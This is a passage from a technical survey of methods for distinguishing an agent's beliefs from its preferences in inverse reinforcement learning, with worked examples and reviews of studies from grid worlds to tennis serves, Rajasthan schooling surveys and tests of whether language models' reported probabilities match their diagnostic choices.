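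Evans and colleagues tested this by asking 31 people to explain the doughnut episode and 40 to explain the long route, in their own words and without being told what the walker knew. Both the people and the model gave false beliefs and preferences more weight than temptation. In a further test, the walker chose doughnuts in two episodes and the café in a third. The model put the probability that she preferred the café at 59 per cent, and 54 per cent of 50 people thought she did. A model without temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts. The human result is too close to an even split to show much, except that people don't simply count choices.

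These tests compare the model with human judges, who can also be wrong about what someone wants. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority for future work.

### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

If the observer knows what the agent wants in some tasks, it can learn the agent's beliefs from those tasks and then use those beliefs to infer rewards in other tasks. Reddy and colleagues took this approach in 2018.

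In the two-door example, suppose we pay the agent to bring us coffee, and know that the payment makes coffee worth 2 units more to it than tea. The agent opens door A 88 per cent of the time, which means log-odds of 2. Since (2q − 1) · 2 = 2, q = 1, so the agent must be certain that the coffee is behind A, whether or not it is. Later the agent chooses a drink for itself and again opens A 88 per cent of the time. We already know that q = 1, so D = 2, which means the agent prefers coffee to tea.

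This works only if we have the right reward for the first task. If the payment really made coffee worth only 1 unit more, an agent with q = 1 would have log-odds of 1. We would conclude that 2q − 1 = 0.5, so the agent was only 75 per cent sure. When it later chose for itself with log-odds of 2, we would infer D = 4, twice the true strength of its preference.

For chains of decisions, Reddy and colleagues fit a table or neural network of action values Q for each training task, along with one model of the believed dynamics that all the tasks share. They look for values that make the recorded actions probable while also satisfying the equation

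Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ p̂(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where p̂ is the believed dynamics and r is the known reward. The two sides won't match exactly during fitting, so the algorithm adds a penalty proportional to the square of the difference. This avoids solving the whole planning problem again each time p̂ changes.

In a simulated grid world, a standard IRL algorithm that assumed the real dynamics failed to recover the rewards of a user with false beliefs. The same algorithm recovered them accurately when Reddy and colleagues gave it the user's beliefs, which they had learned from other tasks. They also tried estimating beliefs and rewards at the same time, using a variant of the 2016 algorithm from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*. This did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. According to Reddy and colleagues,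 the 2016 experiments hadn't tested whether the algorithm could estimate both together, because those experiments constrained the agent's beliefs to match the real dynamics.

With human players, Reddy and colleagues tested only the belief estimates. The 12 Lunar Lander players tried to land at nine different sites, each treated as a separate task with a known goal. The fitted beliefs described a slower game than the real one, consistent with players who underestimated gravity and crashed. Reddy and colleagues then used a program to calculate where each key press would have taken the lander under the believed physics and take the real action that came closest to that result.

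With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. They also took 84 actions a minute, up from 18.

This result less clearly confirms what the players believed. The assistance reduced the lander's average speed by 30 per cent, which would probably help anyone. A player who understood the physics but reacted slowly might also look like someone who expected a slower game. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar alternative, that people know the real dynamics but find them too demanding to plan with, so they use a simpler version. Their belief models were also small, with at most seven parameters for the continuous tasks.

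### Beliefs that change with the evidence

An agent that can't see everything has to keep revising its beliefs, and the pattern of these revisions can help distinguish its beliefs from its wants. *Inverse Rational Control* simulates an animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and a coloured light on each box is an unreliable sign of whether it contains food. Opening a box subtracts 0.3 units from the animal's reward, each move subtracts 0.2, and food adds 1.

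The animal understands how the task works but has some of the numbers wrong. In the first box, food appears in an empty box with probability 0.15 per time step and disappears with probability 0.05. The animal thinks these are 0.2 and 0.1. Three steps after it empties the box, the chance of finding food there, ignoring the light, is 37 per cent. The animal puts it at 44 per cent, so it comes back too soon.

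The animal values opening the box at this point at 0.44 − 0.30 = 0.14, ignoring any effect on later choices. An observer who assumed that the animal knew the correct rates would use a 37 per cent chance of food, and could get the same value only by setting the cost of opening at 0.23. The observer would then mistake the animal's false belief for a greater willingness to work.

To separate beliefs from rewards, the method assumes that the animal updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and that the penalty for opening a box is constant. When the light changes colour, the animal's beliefs change by an amount that depends on its assumptions about food and lights, while the penalty stays the same. The fitting algorithm, expectation-maximisation, alternates between estimating the animal's beliefs at each moment from the current guess about its assumptions and penalties, and revising that guess to make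 the recorded actions more probable.

After 5,000 time steps, the estimates were close to the true values, but their errors were related. In the fitted model, food appeared more often and disappeared less often than the animal believed. This alone would have led to more box opening, but the estimated cost of opening a box was too high, which offset the effect. A second simulated animal with the fitted values opened boxes and changed location about as often as the original. Behaviour can therefore match closely even when the estimated beliefs and rewards contain errors that cancel out. More data should shrink these errors if the model is right.

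*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* applies inverse rational control to continuous movement. A simulated agent steers through a virtual world towards a "firefly" that flashes briefly and vanishes. Recomputing the best behaviour for every guess about the agent would be slow, so the algorithm first trains a neural network to act well under the whole range of possible assumptions and rewards. It then searches this range for the values that make the recorded movements most probable.

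In the demonstrations, the algorithm recovered how far the agent thought each command would move it and how much random drift it expected. The true value lay within the 95 per cent confidence interval in almost all cases. None of the recovered quantities was a reward, so the demonstrations show that the method can learn beliefs but not that it can separate them from unknown rewards. The paper says that inferring beliefs and rewards together is ill-posed in general and requires a sufficiently constrained model. It also warns that the fitted agent is rational by construction, so fitting the model to a real animal doesn't establish that the model describes the animal's behaviour.

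### Inferring what the agent understands

Rane and colleagues restrict the possible beliefs much further. The walker in their mazes either notices the passable lighter squares, called notches, or doesn't.

A small calculation shows how much effect this restriction has. Suppose the walker goes to the pink goal in the first maze and the yellow goal in the other two, where pink is reachable only through notches. Suppose also that it goes to its preferred goal 95 per cent of the time when both goals look reachable.

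| Walker | Likelihood of the three routes |
|---|---|
| Prefers pink, notices notches | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 |
| Prefers pink, doesn't notice | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.950 |
| Prefers yellow, notices notches | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |
| Prefers yellow, doesn't notice | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.050 |

With equal priors, an observer who considers all four walkers assigns a probability of 91 per cent to a preference for pink. An observer who assumes that every walker notices the notches considers only two of the four, and is 95 per cent confident that the walker prefers yellow. To separate what the walker wants from what it understands, the first observer assumes that neither changes between mazes and that the only possible misunderstanding is failing to notice the notches.

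In the 2023 experiment, 98 or 99 per cent of participants correctly judged which goal the walker preferred when it noticed the notches or preferred yellow anyway. In the hard case, where the walker preferred pink but didn't notice the notches, 70 per cent did. The average judgements correlated at 0.97 with the joint model and at 0.76 with the model that inferred only rewards.

These correlations come from just four scenarios, so the difference between them is weak evidence. The instructions also told participants that people always choose their preferred colour if they think they can get to it, and that some might not be paying attention to the notches. The experiment therefore shows that most people can reason this way when someone explains the assumptions to them, but not that they would consider a misunderstanding unprompted.

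Rane and colleagues also cite a bound on how much an observer can lose by ignoring the difference between the real dynamics T and the dynamics T̃ that a person plans with. The loss, measured as a difference in long-run reward, is at most

γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T − T̃‖₁

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute value, and the last term adds up the differences in probability between T and T̃ for the action where they disagree most. For an agent that is certain of the wrong outcome, this sum is 2, its largest possible value. With γ = 0.9, the bound is then 180 · R_max. But long-run reward can only range from −10 · R_max to 10 · R_max, so no loss could exceed 20 · R_max anyway. The bound is informative about small mistakes, and tells the observer nothing about confident ones.

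Rane and colleagues accept that people might misunderstand countless features of a real situation, and that a model with only one hard-coded misunderstanding would not be enough. Banerjee and colleagues' 2025 attention model allows for many more, but they assumed the rewards were known when they tested it.

### A prior that favours accurate beliefs

An observer might reasonably expect an expert to know how the world works. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this expectation into a prior that gives more weight to beliefs that predict what actually happened. Its logarithm is, up to a constant,

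λ · Σ log p̂(s′ | s, a)

where the sum covers all the recorded transitions. The number λ represents how accurate the observer expects the agent's beliefs to be. At zero, the record of what happened has no effect on the prior, and as λ grows the believed dynamics have to match the record ever more closely.

This prior heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose a driver who thinks the motorway will make her late takes it 14 times and always arrives on time. If the belief attributed to her gives this outcome a probability of zero, the prior rules that belief out for any λ above zero. If the belief gives it a probability of 0.01, the prior multiplies the belief's weight by 0.01 to the power 14λ, compared with 1 for the accurate belief. With λ = 0.001 this factor is 0.94, which hardly matters, but with λ = 0.5 it is 10⁻¹⁴. The observer will then almost certainly conclude that she avoids the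 motorway because she dislikes it. That would be a mistake if she hadn't noticed that she arrived on time, because the prior treats every recorded transition as something the agent should have learned from.

Wei and colleagues were interested in a different benefit, which is that a machine trained on the inferred reward avoids trouble in situations the expert's record doesn't cover. They explain this by breaking down the log-probability of the expert's actions. With the noise scale set to 1, its discounted sum is, on average,

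Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) − V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ⁺¹ Σₛ′ [p̂(s′ | sₜ, aₜ) − p(s′ | sₜ, aₜ)] · V(s′)

The first term is the reward the expert collected. The second subtracts the value it expected from the starting state. The last term is the expert's excess optimism about its own actions. This same quantity appeared as an error in the inferred reward when the observer used the real dynamics.

If nothing keeps the beliefs accurate, a fitting algorithm can raise the score by modeling the expert as too optimistic about the actions it took. A large λ prevents this, because p̂ then has to match p along the expert's path and the last term almost disappears. The algorithm can still raise the score by reducing V(s₀), the value the expert expected at the start. To do this, it lowers the rewards for actions the expert didn't take and makes those actions lead to worse states in the believed dynamics. A machine that plans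 with these dynamics keeps to actions the expert is known to have taken.

This is a doubtful way to infer the expert's beliefs, because the pessimism about untried actions comes from the fitting procedure and the expert may not have shared it.

In a 5 × 5 grid, an expert walked to one corner, where all the reward was. Wei and colleagues expressed the inferred reward as a distribution over squares. With λ = 0.001, only 21 per cent of it was on the correct corner, compared with 43 per cent for λ = 0.5 and 41 per cent for λ = 10. A conventional method that first estimated the dynamics and then the reward put 36 per cent there. With λ = 0.001, the believed dynamics also included many impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal, as the analysis of optimism predicts.

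The method also worked on simulated robots with only ten expert demonstrations for each. At least one of its two versions was usually among the best performers across nine combinations of robot and dataset. Wei and colleagues report that their method outperformed the other algorithms in six of them. The experts were chosen for their good performance, so the tests don't measure how well the method handles a mistaken agent. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of a prior for biased people to future work. They cite several earlier studies that used similar models to understand human biases in simple settings, including Gong and Zhang's *What is it you really want of me?* (2020), on learning rewards from people with biased beliefs about the dynamics.

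### Learning the planner itself

All these methods specify in advance how an agent turns beliefs and desires into actions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn this from data instead in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They trained a neural network planner that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. The planner doesn't represent beliefs separately, so if someone is overconfident, it has to learn to plan as an overconfident person would.

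Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, because an unrestricted planner could make any reward fit any behaviour. Each of their two algorithms adds another assumption. The first is given the person's rewards in some tasks, learns the planner from those tasks, and uses it to infer the rewards in the rest. The second is given no rewards and relies on the assumption that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the planner, a neural network, to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

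They tested both on simulated people in 14 × 14 mazes, with 8,000 demonstrations in each experiment. Some simulated people were overconfident, meaning they overestimated the chance that a move would have its most likely result. Others were underconfident, short-sighted or prone to temptation. They scored each test by the true reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

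| Method | Average over all simulated people | Overconfident | Overconfident with noisy choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume optimal choice | 67.0 | 87.5 | 7.0 |
| Network trained to assume noisy rationality | 79.7 | 70.7 | 84.1 |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5 | 82.1 | 79.2 |
| Planner learned without known rewards | 86.4 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Exact planner, almost no noise assumed | 71.9 | 97.5 | 8.7 |

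On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. But neural networks plan only approximately. For overconfident people who didn't make random errors, an exact planner that ignored their overconfidence scored 97.5 per cent, well above either learned planner. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. However, the exact planner fails almost completely when people's choices are noisy and it doesn't account for the noise, as the last column of the table shows.

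Overconfidence does little harm in these mazes partly because of how the machine is scored. The machine earns most of the reward if it finds the best square and stays there, and an overconfident person still heads for that square. Many errors about how much the person liked the other squares would not affect the score.

The assumption of near-optimality is essential. Without the initial training on an optimal agent, the second algorithm earned only 2.6 per cent of the possible reward. Yet this version correctly predicted 73 per cent of overconfident people's moves in new mazes with the same rewards, compared with 64 per cent for the version with the initial training. The inferred reward was useless on its own, even though it predicted behaviour well when combined with the planner.

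Shah and colleagues suggested a middle ground between learning everything and assuming a particular bias. Chan and colleagues' 2021 simulations give this some support, since assuming the right kind of bias often helped even when the assumed strength was wrong.

### Agent models written by language models

Most of the earlier designs require a researcher to decide which beliefs and goals the agent might have. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to do this instead. The system answers questions about what people in a story or video want, believe or will do next.

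The language model first extracts the person's actions and situation. It then proposes a small model of the person, which may contain only a goal or may also include beliefs and observations, and lists a few possible values for each. For every link in this model, it estimates a probability, such as how likely someone is to open the fridge if they want an apple and believe there is one inside. An ordinary Bayesian calculation combines these estimates into an answer.

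If the answer is too uncertain, the system tries adding another variable or an earlier moment in the story. It scores each version of the model by

U = −H − α · n

where H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of how uncertain it is, n is the number of hidden variables, and α sets the penalty for complexity. The system stops when the score is high enough or when it can find no further improvement.

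Zhang and colleagues tested the system on five sets of questions, with GPT-4o as the language model. The system answered 81 per cent correctly on average, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-4o alone and 83 per cent for a version in which people specified the agent models by hand. The largest gain was on a set of long stories based on video and text, where accuracy rose from 44 to 76 per cent. The added structure helped GPT-4o, but the gain may be quite different for newer models.

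The system uses the language model's estimates of what people usually want, notice and do to separate beliefs from goals. This should work well when the true explanation is an ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues report that the system sometimes proposes irrelevant possibilities, gives inaccurate probabilities when several possibilities are similar, or fails to add a variable that matters.

The scoring rule could cause the last of these problems when an agent is confidently mistaken, because it rewards certainty rather than accuracy. Suppose tea is behind door A and coffee is behind door B, and a person opens door A nine times out of ten. A model that includes only the person's goal, and assumes they know where the drinks are, will give a probability close to one that they want tea. A larger model also includes their belief about the doors as a variable, with both locations and both tastes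 equally likely beforehand. A coffee drinker who is certain that the coffee is behind A fits the observations exactly as well as a tea drinker who knows it is behind B, so the probability of tea falls to one half. The larger model's uncertainty is justified, but the system would keep the smaller model because the scoring rule penalizes higher entropy and extra variables.

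## Gathering evidence that separates belief from desire

A mistaken coffee drinker and a well-informed tea drinker open the same doors, so an observer can't tell them apart by which doors they open and needs other evidence. Sometimes the observer can change the agent's situation. If not, the observer may be able to watch the agent in a setting where everyone knows what it wants, ask it questions, or offer it bets. If none of these is possible, the observer can still wait and see what the agent learns.

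### Labelling the doors

In the two-door example, the agent opens door A 88 per cent of the time, so (2q − 1)D = 2. Here q is the probability it assigns to the coffee being behind A, and D is the strength of its preference for coffee, measured in units of noise.

Now we label each door with the drink behind it, and the agent picks the coffee door 98.2 per cent of the time, which means log-odds of 4. An agent that has read the labels is certain where the coffee is, so these log-odds equal D. With D = 4, the earlier equation becomes

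(2q − 1) · 4 = 2

and q = 0.75. Before we added the labels, the agent thought the coffee was probably behind A but wasn't sure.

The observer doesn't need to know where the coffee was at the start. Log-odds of 2 with the labels would have indicated a coffee drinker who was certain the coffee was behind A, and log-odds of −2 a tea drinker who was certain it was behind B. With 1,000 choices in each setting, the standard error of the estimate q = 0.75 is about 0.02. The method can also reveal that something is wrong: if the log-odds with labels were only 1, then 2q − 1 would have to be 2, which is impossible for any belief.

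The calculation assumes that the agent's taste stays the same, that it trusts the labels and that its choices are equally noisy in both settings. If the agent thinks each label has only a 90 per cent chance of being right, the log-odds with labels are 0.8D, so D = 5 and q = 0.7. The assumption about noise matters more. If labels made the choice easier and halved the noise, D would be only 2 in the original units and q would be 1. The same two numbers could therefore come from a fairly confident agent or a certain one.

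### Two environments

Labels help because they change the agent's expectations and leave its reward alone. The two-environment result of Cao and colleagues works in a similar way for chains of decisions. In a single environment, their reward formula leaves the value function V free. If the observer sees the agent follow policy π₁ in one environment and π₂ in another, and the reward is the same in both, the two formulas for the reward must agree. Setting them equal gives

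σ log [π₁(a | s) / π₂(a | s)] = V₂(s) − V₁(s) + γ Σₛ′ [p₁(s′ | s, a) · V₁(s′) − p₂(s′ | s, a) · V₂(s′)]

for every state and action. The left side comes from the observed behaviour. If the observer also knows the dynamics p₁ and p₂, only the values V₁ and V₂ are unknown. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 equations for 20 unknowns.

These equations determine the reward up to an added constant exactly when the environments differ enough that any other change to the reward would change behaviour in at least one of them. Two copies of one environment fail this condition. Two nearly identical environments may meet it, but then small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the inferred reward. The theorem also covers two agents who share a reward function but discount the future at different rates.

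Cao and colleagues assume that the agent plans with the real dynamics in both environments. The observer can partly test this assumption. Because a constant always remains free, the equations can fix only 19 of the 20 unknowns, which leaves 11 equations as checks. If the observer is wrong about what the agent expects, usually no reward will satisfy all the equations.

Some mistakes go unnoticed, however, particularly in small problems with no more equations than unknowns. In the earlier example, the driver wrongly believes that the motorway is shut, and the observer attributes her log-odds of 1.8 to a liking for the longer road. If roadworks also slow the longer road and she hears about them, she will expect to be late either way and use the two roads equally often.

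The observer thinks that she still expects the motorway to get her home on time. Her even split then seems to show that being on time exactly offsets her liking for the longer road, so being on time must be worth 1.8 / 0.9 = 2 to her. This value is correct, and the observer's model fits both sets of choices perfectly, but she has no liking for the longer road. The roadworks didn't expose her mistake about the motorway because they only changed her expectations about the longer road. To expose it, the observer would have to change what she believes about the motorway, for example by showing her a live traffic map.

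### Environments the observer designs

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose the environments in which the agent acts. They separate two reasons why behaviour might not reveal a reward. The first is that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change what an optimal agent does in any environment. They consider this harmless, like the choice between dollars and cents. The second is that the observer hasn't yet tried the right experiment.

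If the observer can set the dynamics freely, it needs very few experiments. It first finds the agent's favourite state by pairing the states off. In each state of a pair, the agent can either stay or move to the other one, and its choice shows which it prefers. One experiment tests every pair at once and halves the number of candidates, so with 100 states the observer needs about seven experiments to find the favourite state and another seven to find the worst.

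The observer then offers the agent a choice in each remaining state between staying there permanently and taking a gamble between the best state and the worst. This is the method of the holiday lotteries, applied to every state at once. Each experiment halves the range of possible rewards for each state, so seven more experiments determine every reward to within a hundredth of the scale. In general, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error the observer will accept.

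Few observers have this much control, so Amin and Singh also tested a simulated experimenter who could only add walls to a 10 × 10 maze. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. In each round, the algorithm considered a sample of mazes and picked the one it estimated would rule out the most reward functions in the worst case. After 25 mazes, the largest error for any square averaged 0.27. The better of two methods that chose mazes at random had an error of 0.97, and the lowest error from a single maze was above 5.

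These experiments depend heavily on the agent understanding each new environment. Amin and Singh assume that the agent always acts optimally, and they discard any reward function under which its behaviour would be a mistake. But a real mouse in a new maze doesn't know where the walls are. If it walks away from the cheese because it wrongly expects a dead end, the algorithm permanently rules out the true reward function. Misjudged odds also distort the estimated rewards. Suppose a state is three quarters of the way up the agent's scale, and the agent optimistically treats a 60 per cent chance of the best state as 75 per cent. The search then settles on 0.6 for that state instead of 0.75.

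A new environment can reveal something that the old ones couldn't, but the agent is more likely to have false beliefs about it. Letting the agent practise in each maze before the observer records its choices would help, though this takes time and works only if practice corrects those beliefs.

### Cases where the goal is known

An observer can sometimes fix the agent's reward and infer its beliefs, rather than the reverse. In the tennis study that Rawat and Rust describe, Anderson and colleagues (2025) set the server's reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The states are the possible scores, the actions are serve directions, and the unknown beliefs are the probabilities the server assigns to moving from one score to the next.

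A simplified calculation shows how a known goal helps. Suppose a server thinks he will win the point with probability x if he serves wide and y if he serves down the middle. Let h be how much winning the point, rather than losing it, raises his chance of winning the game. The log-odds of serving wide are then

h · (x − y) / σ

The stakes h depend on the score and on how good he thinks he is. A player who expects to win 70 per cent of points has a 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84 per cent chance of winning the game from deuce, where the scores are level and the next player to lead by two points wins. If he is a point ahead, he wins the game if he wins the next point and returns to deuce if he loses it, so h = 1 − 0.84 = 0.16. If he is a point behind, he returns to deuce if he wins the point and loses the game if he loses it, so h = 0.84. His log-odds in favour of his better serve should therefore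 be about five times as large when he is behind. For a player who expects to win half the points, h is 0.5 at both scores, so his log-odds should be the same at both.

The ratio between the two sets of log-odds thus indicates how confident the server is, and the noise scale cancels out. The size of x − y is harder to learn, because in this simple version the observer can't distinguish a large difference in a noisy player from a small difference in a careful one. Rawat and Rust note that the published result also relies on restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs.

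A mistake about the goal would cause a mistake about the beliefs. A player might avoid his most effective serve because his shoulder is sore, or because he is saving it for a more important game in the match. An observer who assumes the player cares only about winning the current game will infer that he thinks the serve is worse than he does.

Beliefs learned this way help infer other rewards only when the agent relies on the same beliefs. This was true in Reddy and colleagues' experiments because all the tasks used the same controls. But knowing a tennis player's beliefs about his serve won't help explain why he takes the longer road home.

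### Asking questions

People can often say what they expect, and a survey can describe situations that the researcher could never create. *Revealed Beliefs and the Marriage Market Return to Education*, a study of parents in the Indian state of Rajasthan, uses hypothetical choices to learn both what parents want for their daughters and what they believe. It does this mainly by varying how much information about the future the questions include.

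Suppose parents choose between two descriptions of a girl's life that differ only in the quality of her marriage match, and their log-odds of choosing the better match are 3. A second question holds the match fixed and offers an extra year of school, which they choose with log-odds of 0.2. Both questions specify everything that happens, so the answers reflect preferences alone. A third question offers the extra year but leaves the match out, and the log-odds rise to 1.1. The parents must be filling in the missing information with their own expectations. If x and y are their probabilities of a better match with and without the extra year,

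0.2 + 3 · (x − y) = 1.1

so x − y = 0.3. These parents believe that another year of school raises the chance of a better match by 30 percentage points. The numbers are invented, but the logic is the same as for the labelled doors. An observer who had seen only the third answer might have thought that they valued schooling for its own sake.

In the study's simulations, removing the perceived benefit of education in the marriage market cut the number of girls still in school at 16 by 60 per cent, and almost none stayed until 18. If the estimates are right, much of what looks like a desire for education is a belief, accurate or not, that education improves a girl's marriage prospects.

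Five years later, the researchers collected new data from the same families and found that the survey responses had accurately predicted how long the girls stayed in school. This is some reassurance that people hadn't answered the hypothetical questions carelessly or said what they thought the interviewer wanted to hear. It is weaker evidence that the split between belief and desire is correct, because a model that misclassified the belief as a love of education could predict the same schooling as long as the marriage market didn't change.

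A more direct approach is to ask agents what they believe. A shopper may pay extra for a food because she cares about safety, or because she thinks this food is much safer than the others. Lusk, Schroeder and Tonsor (2014), in *Distinguishing beliefs from preferences in food choice*, used data from three experiments and found that accounting for shoppers' measured beliefs could substantially change what the results implied. The distinction matters because better information could change what the shopper buys if her belief is false, but not if she knows the food is only slightly safer and thinks that is worth paying for.

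The trouble with direct questions is that people may have no reason to think hard or answer honestly. Researchers often deal with this by paying for accuracy. For example, they might ask for a probability z that an event will happen, and deduct (1 − z)² from the payment if it does and z² if it doesn't. A person who believes the probability is q expects to lose

q(1 − z)² + (1 − q)z²

which is smallest when z = q. She therefore does best by reporting what she really believes, provided she simply wants as much money as possible on average. However, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, cite evidence that asking people for their beliefs can affect what they do afterwards. A driver who has just had to estimate the chance that the motorway is shut may decide to check.

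### Offering bets

The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued in the late 2000s that choices that include bets can reveal mistakes as well as preferences. A person's bets on an event show how likely she thinks it is, and an observer can compare this with its actual probability.

We could offer the driver a free choice between a ticket that pays £10 if the motorway is open and one that pays £10 if it is shut. She will take the second if she avoids the motorway because she thinks it is shut, and the first if she knows it is open but likes the scenery on the longer road. Her taste in scenery doesn't affect the value of either ticket, so her choice can distinguish two explanations that fit her driving equally well.

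This assumes that £10 is worth the same to her whether the motorway is open or shut, but many events change how much money is worth to a person. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she will lose her job, and that extra money would be worth four times as much to her if she did. One ticket pays £10 if she loses the job and another pays £10 if she keeps it. If we count £10 as worth 1 to her while she is employed, the first ticket is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and the second is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. She doesn't mind which she gets, so an observer who ignored the changing value of money would conclude that she thinks she has a 50 per cent chance of losing her job.

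Economists call this state-dependent utility. In general, her bets reveal only the product of two ratios: the odds she gives the event, and the value of the prize if the event happens divided by its value if it doesn't. The bets therefore can't separate probability from utility here, as they were meant to.

The problem is less serious for the driver because she is certain that the motorway is shut. She would give up £1,000 payable if it is open in exchange for £1 payable if it is shut. To explain this without attributing a false belief to her, the observer would have to suppose that she values a pound over a thousand times as much when the motorway is shut, which is absurd.

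Romeo's case is much harder because he has no use for money if Juliet is dead. A ticket that pays if she is dead is therefore worthless to him, and so is one that pays if she is alive, because he is sure she isn't. He would show no interest in either, so the observer would learn nothing about what he believes. The observer would have to find something Romeo still values, or a bet on a related fact that matters less to him, such as what was in the bottle.

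In *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2017), Baccelli replies that an observer can still identify beliefs when utility depends on the state, but only by using preferences that go beyond choices. For example, we might ask the woman to imagine that she has a 50 per cent chance of losing her job. Suppose she says she would then be indifferent between £10 if she loses it and £40 if she keeps it. If each extra pound is worth as much to her as the last, money is worth four times as much to her without a job. Her indifference between the two real £10 tickets then means she thinks she is four times as likely to keep her job as to lose it, which puts her chance of losing it at 20 per cent.

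The hypothetical question about the bets fixes the belief, as the labels did for the doors, so the observer can measure the value. But nobody can watch her choose under a belief she doesn't hold, so an economist who accepts only real choices as evidence can't use her answer. Someone who wants to know what she believes has good reason to use it, though people can be wrong about what they would prefer in circumstances they have never faced.

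### Watching the agent learn

An observer who can't ask or intervene may still learn what an agent wants by watching it correct a mistake, if the observer knows what the agent has just discovered. Suppose an agent opens door A and finds tea, and the drinks stay where they are. If it has noticed what it found and prefers coffee with D = 2, it opens B the next day 88 per cent of the time. If it prefers tea equally strongly, it opens B only 12 per cent of the time. A switch to B therefore multiplies the odds that the agent prefers coffee by 0.88 / 0.12, or about 7.4.

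*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder version in which the observer sees what the agent does but not the rewards it receives. One example is a film recommender whose user is still finding out which films she likes. The paper examines what the observer can infer under two assumptions about how well the agent learns.

The weaker assumption is that the agent has no regret in the long run. Its regret is the total reward it would have earned by always taking the best action, minus what it earned. "No regret" means that the regret grows more slowly than the number of choices. For example, if the regret after T choices is √T, it is 10 after 100 choices and 100 after 10,000, so the average regret per choice falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

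The observer can then simply assume that the agent's last action is the best one. It will repeat the agent's mistakes one step late, so its total loss is at most 1 more than the agent's. If there are several states, the observer copies the agent's last action in each state, and the extra loss is at most the number of states.

The observer can't count on learning anything more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any method of estimating the full reward function, there is a no-regret agent for which the method's total error grows in proportion to the number of choices. An agent that has settled on the best film may never show whether the second best was nearly as good or terrible.

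The stronger assumption is that the agent is noisily rational and that its estimates of the rewards approach the true values. The sum of its errors may grow without limit, but their average must shrink to zero. The observer can then choose the rewards that would make a fully informed agent's action frequencies match the overall frequencies observed. Since adding a constant to every reward doesn't change these frequencies, the observer also has to fix the sum of the rewards.

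In the two-door example, suppose the coffee is behind A, but for the first 50 choices a coffee drinker with D = 2 is certain it is behind B. The drinker then learns that it is behind A and, apart from noise, chooses A after that.

| Total choices | Expected share of A | Estimated D |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12% | −2 |
| 100 | 50% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 84% | 1.68 |
| 10,000 | 88% | 1.96 |

The early mistakes stay in the record, but they count for less and less. An observer who knew when the agent learned the truth could do much better by discarding the first 50 choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove bounds on the error of this averaging method, both for single choices and for situations with many states. They conjecture that some method can also match the agent's long-run choice probabilities with a total error that grows only as √T.

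All these guarantees assume that the agent's beliefs become accurate, or at least that it ends up acting as if they were. The driver who tries the motorway only once in 8,000 trips will probably never discover her mistake, so she is neither kind of learner. The method also requires the agent to make many choices in a stable situation, and the noisily rational version requires the observer to know the noise scale.

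### Checking whether reported beliefs guide choices

Suppose a language model gives medical advice and rarely asks patients follow-up questions. It might be overconfident about its diagnosis, or it might act as if questions were a heavy burden on the patient. Yamin and colleagues use this example to explain why a developer would want to know what a model believes. The developer can ask the model for a probability, but its answer may be unrelated to how it makes decisions.

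Yamin and colleagues developed two tests that compare a model's reported probabilities with its choices. They show the model a patient's details and ask how likely the patient is to have a condition. In a separate conversation, they show it the same details and ask it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Using separate conversations prevents the first answer from influencing the second, which is hard to do with people.

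The sufficiency test checks whether the reported probability reflects all the information the model uses to make its decision. If it does, the model's decisions should give no further clue about who is ill among patients with the same reported probability. Among patients given a 30 per cent chance of being ill, for example, 45 per cent of those the model diagnosed as ill might really be ill, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Its decisions would then have used information that the reported probability left out.

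The monotonicity test checks whether choices follow the reported probability. As the reported chance of illness rises, the model should shift towards actions that are relatively better when the patient is ill.

Neither test requires knowing the model's utilities. Yamin and colleagues prove that if the reports and choices pass both, some set of utilities would lead an approximately rational agent with the reported beliefs to act the same way. Their definition of approximately rational includes the noisily rational formula and many other kinds of noise. They assume that utility depends only on the action and the patient's true condition. If it could depend directly on the patient's details, any behaviour would fit.

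The study tested two versions of GPT-5, with high and minimal reasoning, along with DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025. The four tasks were diagnosing structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children. Each model was given 200 cases per task, five times each.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To measure how much information the reported probabilities left out, Yamin and colleagues trained a separate program to use them to predict who was ill, then added the model's decision as an input. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by 15 per cent on average for Llama and by about 5 or 6 per cent for each of the other models, though it made no measurable difference in several combinations. Adjusting the reported probabilities to match the real frequencies of illness didn't remove the failures, so probabilities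 that were consistently too high or too low don't fully explain them.

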